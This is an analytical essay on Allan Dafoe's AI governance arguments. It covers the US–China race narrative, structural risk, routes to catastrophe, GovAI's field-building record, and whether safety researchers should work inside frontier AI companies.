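Companies have reasons to promote the story of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that opponents of a Californian bill requiring safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2017, the year of Dafoe's talks, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in funding. One official decided it was a sales pitch. But China's main plan for AI focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI.

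This weakens the claim that two governments are racing towards the same goal. It weakens Dafoe's argument less, because his argument only requires developers to believe that coming first is worth a great deal. American companies also compete with one another, whatever China does. And if talk creates part of the race, governments could remove that part more easily than a race driven entirely by the technology. The objection does apply to Dafoe's own wording, since he told the Boston audience that AI was a race between countries as well as companies. He was asking them to prevent that race, but people can use the same description to argue for going faster.

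### Is stopping AI "politically infeasible"?

When someone in Boston asked why humanity shouldn't refrain from building something with a 5% chance of causing extinction, Dafoe pointed to the benefits, such as a cure for Alzheimer's. He added that stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible" even if the risks outweighed the benefits, but he did not say why.

The 2025 interview suggests a reason. Dafoe's doctoral work was on technological determinism, the view that technology drives history more than people's choices do. Critics in the field replied that a close look at any invention shows people making decisions. Dafoe accepts that people can choose locally and for a while. But he argues that societies need resources and must survive their neighbours, so those that reject a useful technology eventually adopt it or lose out to those that have it. He said that technology only opens the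 door and that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe's main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within 15 years Japan had gone through a revolution and begun to modernise.

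The example shows that one country can't abstain forever while others carry on. It doesn't show that an agreement among all the countries able to build the technology would fail, because no outsider could then do what Perry did. Dafoe seems to accept this, since he said in the same interview that global coordination was almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome. The abstention also lasted two centuries, whereas the Boston argument needs only enough delay for testing, and the host spoke of two years.

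More people now want such a delay. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

Even advocating international agreement is hard in Washington. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for more cooperation on regulating AI, at a 2026 Capitol Hill event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America paused, it could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This is the mechanism Dafoe described, and a worldwide halt still looks infeasible. But Transformer also notes that the American and Chinese governments were considering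 official talks on AI. If such talks led to an agreed slowdown, neither country would have to fall behind the other, so Dafoe's phrase may be too strong for that case.

Governments can also try to slow AI development in other countries. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The shortage is one reason Chinese developers have focused on efficiency, and it did not stop DeepSeek from catching up with o1 in four months. Arbel and Tokson think o1 itself weakened the American lead, which had rested largely on chips, by shifting competition to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate.

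Such controls could give American developers a longer lead and more time for testing, but they don't require developers to use the time that way. The controls may also add to enmity, which increases the danger in every version of the race model. By Stafford and colleagues' reasoning, the worst result would be for China to be far enough behind to be desperate but still capable enough to gamble.

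## How did the 2020 essay say that AI governance research does good?

Dafoe's race argument in Boston was about a few developers close to building a superhuman machine. When he published his essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* in September 2020, he still worried about that scenario and thought that racing developers would cut corners. But he now wanted the field to prepare for "more conventional scenarios" as well. He also discussed how a social scientist's research could change what happens, a question he had skipped in Boston.

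### Three pictures of advanced AI

In what Dafoe calls the superintelligence perspective, one or a few AI agents become vastly more capable than people. This perspective is most apt if progress is sudden, for instance because a system rapidly improves itself. Developers would have to make the system safe and avoid racing one another. Someone would then have to settle who controls it and who shares in the benefits, a task Dafoe calls constitution design. In a footnote he cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next 100 years at 1 in 10. That is more than half of Ord's estimate for all causes combined, which is 1 in 6.

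The AI ecology perspective replaces the single agent with many varied systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Together or with people, these systems outperform humans at strategically important tasks. Dafoe cites Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine agents displace biological humans from the economy without any one moment of takeover. He also cites Eric Drexler, who expects many narrow superhuman services and thinks they would be easier to build safely than one general agent.

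In the third picture, AI is a general purpose technology like steam power, electricity or computers. Even mundane AI could then change wages, surveillance, market structure and military power. Dafoe says this is closest to the view of most economists and policy analysts. He had made the same argument in his first interview with 80,000 Hours, when he asked listeners to imagine that algorithms stopped improving. There it was just a fallback for people who doubt superintelligence, but the essay gives it a larger role.

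The three pictures call for different work. Someone who expects a sudden superintelligence should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, and help them develop good safety expertise, organisation and culture. In the other two pictures, the total risk may be just as high, but it is spread over many more scenarios, and existing institutions have more influence on the outcome. Dafoe therefore wanted the AI governance community to be a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

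He admitted that this makes it harder to set priorities, since few subjects are now clearly irrelevant. He didn't say how much weight each picture deserves, so a funder can't use the essay to choose between an economist who studies wages and an expert on how labs make decisions.

### Harm with nobody to blame

People often sort the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system does unintended harm that its developers could in principle have prevented. In both cases, a person or group should have behaved better, often just before the harm. Dafoe adds structural risk, which is harm that arises from the situation in which people act rather than from one person's carelessness or malice. His example is the combustion engine, which helped bring about urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, though it is hard to blame any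 one person for these.

The idea of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a Lawfare article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They suggest asking whether the risk would be about the same if one person had acted differently. If so, the cause is structural. After an avalanche, they say, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off. On one interpretation of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to spread a war that many of them entered defensively. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

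AI could have a similar effect. If it helped states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles, even a state that only wanted to defend itself would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

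This crash was not purely structural by the article's test, because it probably would not have happened if the engineers had left the brake on. The structure explains why they were likely to switch it off, and why another company's engineers might do the same. Structural risk is therefore more useful as a question to ask about any disaster than as a third category of disaster. It also gives AI governance a reason to recruit historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them.

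### Five routes to catastrophe

The essay describes several ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or make one more likely, without a superintelligent agent. Most expand on the four sources of catastrophe in Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

| Route in the essay | How it could do lasting damage | Among the four in 2018? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear instability | Sensors and cyberweapons threaten a state's ability to retaliate, and autonomous weapons escalate a crisis very quickly | Yes, as part of great-power war |
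| Shifts in power | States fight over a changing balance, and trust between them declines | Yes, as part of great-power war |
| Inequality and totalitarianism | Workers lose bargaining power, surveillance protects rulers, and bad values become permanent | Totalitarianism only |
| Weakened public deliberation | Polarised citizens no longer agree on basic facts, so democracies govern AI badly | No |
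| Value erosion | Competitors give up whatever does not help them win | Yes |

The remaining source in the agenda, misaligned superhuman AI, is missing from the table because Dafoe discusses it under the superintelligence perspective.

Shifts in power can lead to war through what political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose AI is about to make one state much stronger than its neighbour. The two could agree on a division of territory today, but the rising state can't credibly promise to respect it once it is stronger. The neighbour may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning, even if neither government is irrational or aggressive.

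Some of these routes would not end humanity's prospects by themselves. For example, a democracy whose citizens can't agree on facts may recover. Dafoe calls such routes "existential risk factors", Ord's term for things that raise existential risk indirectly. He compares reducing them to discouraging smoking, which can be a better way to prevent cancer deaths than investing in chemotherapy. But doctors know roughly how much smoking raises the risk of cancer, and nobody has a comparable figure for how much polarisation raises the risk of extinction.

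The value erosion argument extends the race argument from safety to every other value. In the 2018 version, each competitor repeatedly has to choose between pursuing what it ultimately wants and staying powerful enough to survive, and those that choose survival shape the next round. Dafoe suggests that in the long run, the countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that remain could have values nobody would have chosen.

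Dafoe's present-day examples of value erosion include privacy and relative equality. One reader commented that privacy was a poor example, because governments, which face little competition, had done much of the damage, and consumers had given up the rest in return for better or cheaper services. This is a reasonable objection to the example, because value erosion requires everyone to give up something they would all have preferred to keep, and a person who trades some privacy for a free map may be better off.

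### What a researcher leaves behind

Dafoe explains the benefits of research with a two-stage model. Research creates assets, and those assets later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or an AI researcher. An asset might be a technical solution or a strategic insight, but it might also be a shared understanding of a risk, or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker already trusts.

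Dafoe describes a product model, in which research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This model suits the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knew what the product should do. For AI governance, he preferred a field-building model, in which a project is valuable mostly because it trains people, brings in expertise from other disciplines, gives thoughtful researchers authority and helps junior ones find jobs. He estimated that these benefits make up perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research. For AI safety, he thought the written product accounted for a larger share of the value, but still less than half.

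The 80% figure is a personal judgement, unsupported by measurement, and it greatly affects how a funder should value the research. A funder who counts only the written answers should multiply their value by five if they make up a fifth of the total, but only by two if they make up half. Dafoe pointed out that researchers have an incentive to exaggerate the product model, because grant-makers like a concrete story. He also directed a research centre, and the field-building model helps justify the work of a centre whose papers have not yet changed a policy.

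Dafoe still thought the quality of the papers mattered. Governments award grants for basic research on scientific merit, even though they justify the spending partly by its by-products, such as trained people and new businesses. Similarly, Dafoe thought that trying to produce good research might be the best way to build the field. He added in a footnote that the product model fits better as a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution, such as a constitution for a new institution.

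### Nuclear control in 1945 and 1946

Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched their political consequences, which helped Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on details that Wells could not have known, including espionage, the design of the United Nations, the personalities involved and disputes over Eastern Europe.

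The most serious plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Dafoe thinks it would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost scuttled the plan. He also persuaded American leaders, mistakenly, that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time, which he could do because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's supplies of nuclear material. Bernard Baruch then presented a distorted version of the plan and, in Dafoe's view, did it badly.

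Dafoe concludes that any blueprint for the international control of AI, written many years in advance, is "almost guaranteed to fail". Trying to write one is still useful because it teaches people about the problem. He says he had learned a great deal this way that he couldn't easily write down but could apply when a real situation arose. He therefore argues that the field should develop experts with varied knowledge and "trusted access" to the people in power.

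The Groves episode is good evidence for part of this, since an independent expert with access to the same information could have told American leaders that their monopoly would be short. Bush and Oppenheimer were experts with access, and their expertise helped to produce a serious proposal, but the plan failed anyway. The case therefore doesn't show that more expertise would have brought the United States and the Soviet Union to agree.

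### One field or several?

Another commenter asked why AI governance should be a single category, when preparing for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence seemed to have little in common with protecting equality as ordinary AI spreads through the economy. Someone replied that the two needed overlapping expertise, and that it was too early to specialise because nobody knew which problems were most pressing. The commenter was not convinced, because studying the history of nuclear weapons teaches you little about inequality. By the end of the exchange, the best available definition was roughly "everything non-technical that has to be sorted out".

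In his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022), Dafoe still argued for an "expansive ambitious scope", with close collaboration within the field. The commenter was right that the parts of the field have little theory in common, but they do affect one another. For example, a government that fears its rival will write different competition law for its AI companies, and an expert in only international rivalry or only competition law may miss the connection.

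A more damaging objection is that the field lacked the clarity to know which intermediate goals were good to pursue, as the person who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants later wrote. After hundreds of hours of discussion, the field's most experienced members still disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. This is a problem for field-building because an adviser who wants to speed AI up and one who wants to slow it down both count as growth, even though their work may cancel out.

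The grant-maker's advice was nevertheless close to Dafoe's. People should spend years building credibility to be useful in a "crunch time" when the most important decisions were made. The grant-maker thought that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. One reader replied that some goals were easy to identify, such as equipping officials to decide well. The grant-maker said there was no consensus on that either, often because people doubted it would make a decisive difference. Building credibility first therefore works only if the goals become clearer before those decisions are made.

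### Where GovAI's people went

The field has grown. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. It received 18,000 applications, up from 9,700 a year earlier, and took 74 or 81 fellows (GovAI gives both figures), compared with 5 in its first summer. A year after their fellowship, about 60% of its alumni are in a longer-term AI governance job. The rest are mostly in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety.

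Several people have reached the positions Dafoe had in mind. Jade Leung, who was on GovAI's team in 2019, had become the British Prime Minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute by November 2025. Markus Anderljung, a long-standing GovAI researcher, helped draft the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. The code sets out how companies can meet their legal obligations on systemic risk. Jide Alaga, a GovAI affiliate, co-wrote a rubric for grading companies' safety frameworks. According to GovAI's biography of Alaga, Alaga has worked for METR and is now on Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team.

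These careers support the first stage of Dafoe's model, in which research produces assets, but they are weak evidence of what GovAI added. The programme accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, and people who get through that selection might have found such jobs anyway. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, and comparing them with the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place would be better evidence of GovAI's effect than the 60% figure.

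Evidence is harder to find for the second stage, in which the assets improve a decision. A GovAI researcher served as a vice-chair for the Code of Practice, but nobody knows what it would have contained with someone else in that role. GovAI also advises companies on their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they will stay below them. Its researchers have criticised provisions that let a company weaken its precautions because a competitor has released a risky model. Such provisions make the race problem part of company policy. If companies removed them in response, that would be good evidence of influence, but GovAI reports only the criticism and plans more work on the question in 2026.

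GovAI's written products have also become more specific. One report estimates how much a given advance in AI's biological abilities would raise the risk from a lone attacker. In its main scenario, the annual chance of such an attack causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The uncertainty is large, but a company or regulator could use the method to set a threshold. By the reasoning in Dafoe's footnote, the written product should now account for a larger share of the research's value than it did in 2020.

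### Working inside the companies

Dafoe put his theory into practice by joining DeepMind, at first as head of long-term strategy and governance. By July 2024, according to his biography, he oversaw Google DeepMind's work on dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation protocols. These are components of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, first published that May. In a job advertisement for the Frontier Strategy and Governance team, Google DeepMind says its members brief senior leadership on AGI governance. Google (2026) also describes a forum that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. Governance experts therefore have opportunities to advise decision-makers, but the existence of a briefing or a council does not show that Google has made a safer decision because of it.

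Closeness to a company may also distort the advice. In notes posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one researcher compared the choice to whether someone worried about British rule in India in the 1800s should have joined the colonial administration. The researcher thought many left-wing critics were too sure the answer was no, and some effective altruists were too sure it was yes. The main danger they saw was error rather than greed, because well-meaning insiders might wrongly conclude that the world would be safest if their own company kept as much control as possible. The researcher still wanted a significant share of the field to work with the main developers, alongside independent academics.

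In October 2026, Bengio (2026) went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also described the error in those notes, saying that each American company believes it must come first because only it would use the technology morally. As an alternative, he offered organisations like his own non-profit, LawZero, so he had an interest in recruiting the people he was addressing. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

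Some positions fall between the two. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR as an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. An outside evaluator has less influence over a company's daily decisions than its staff do, but more freedom to publish.

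Bengio also discussed the failure of nuclear control in 1946, but he blamed a race that neither side would leave first, while Dafoe emphasised the people involved. Bengio's explanation is more structural, and it raises a problem for Dafoe's theory. If changing one person's behaviour barely changes a structural risk, then another careful adviser at one company may achieve little while its rivals carry on.

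Dafoe's theory can meet this difficulty if the adviser helps change the situation for everyone, for example by making safety tests that rivals and regulators can check, or by preparing the company to accept a binding agreement. The case for staying is much weaker for someone whose work mainly helps their employer release the next model on time.
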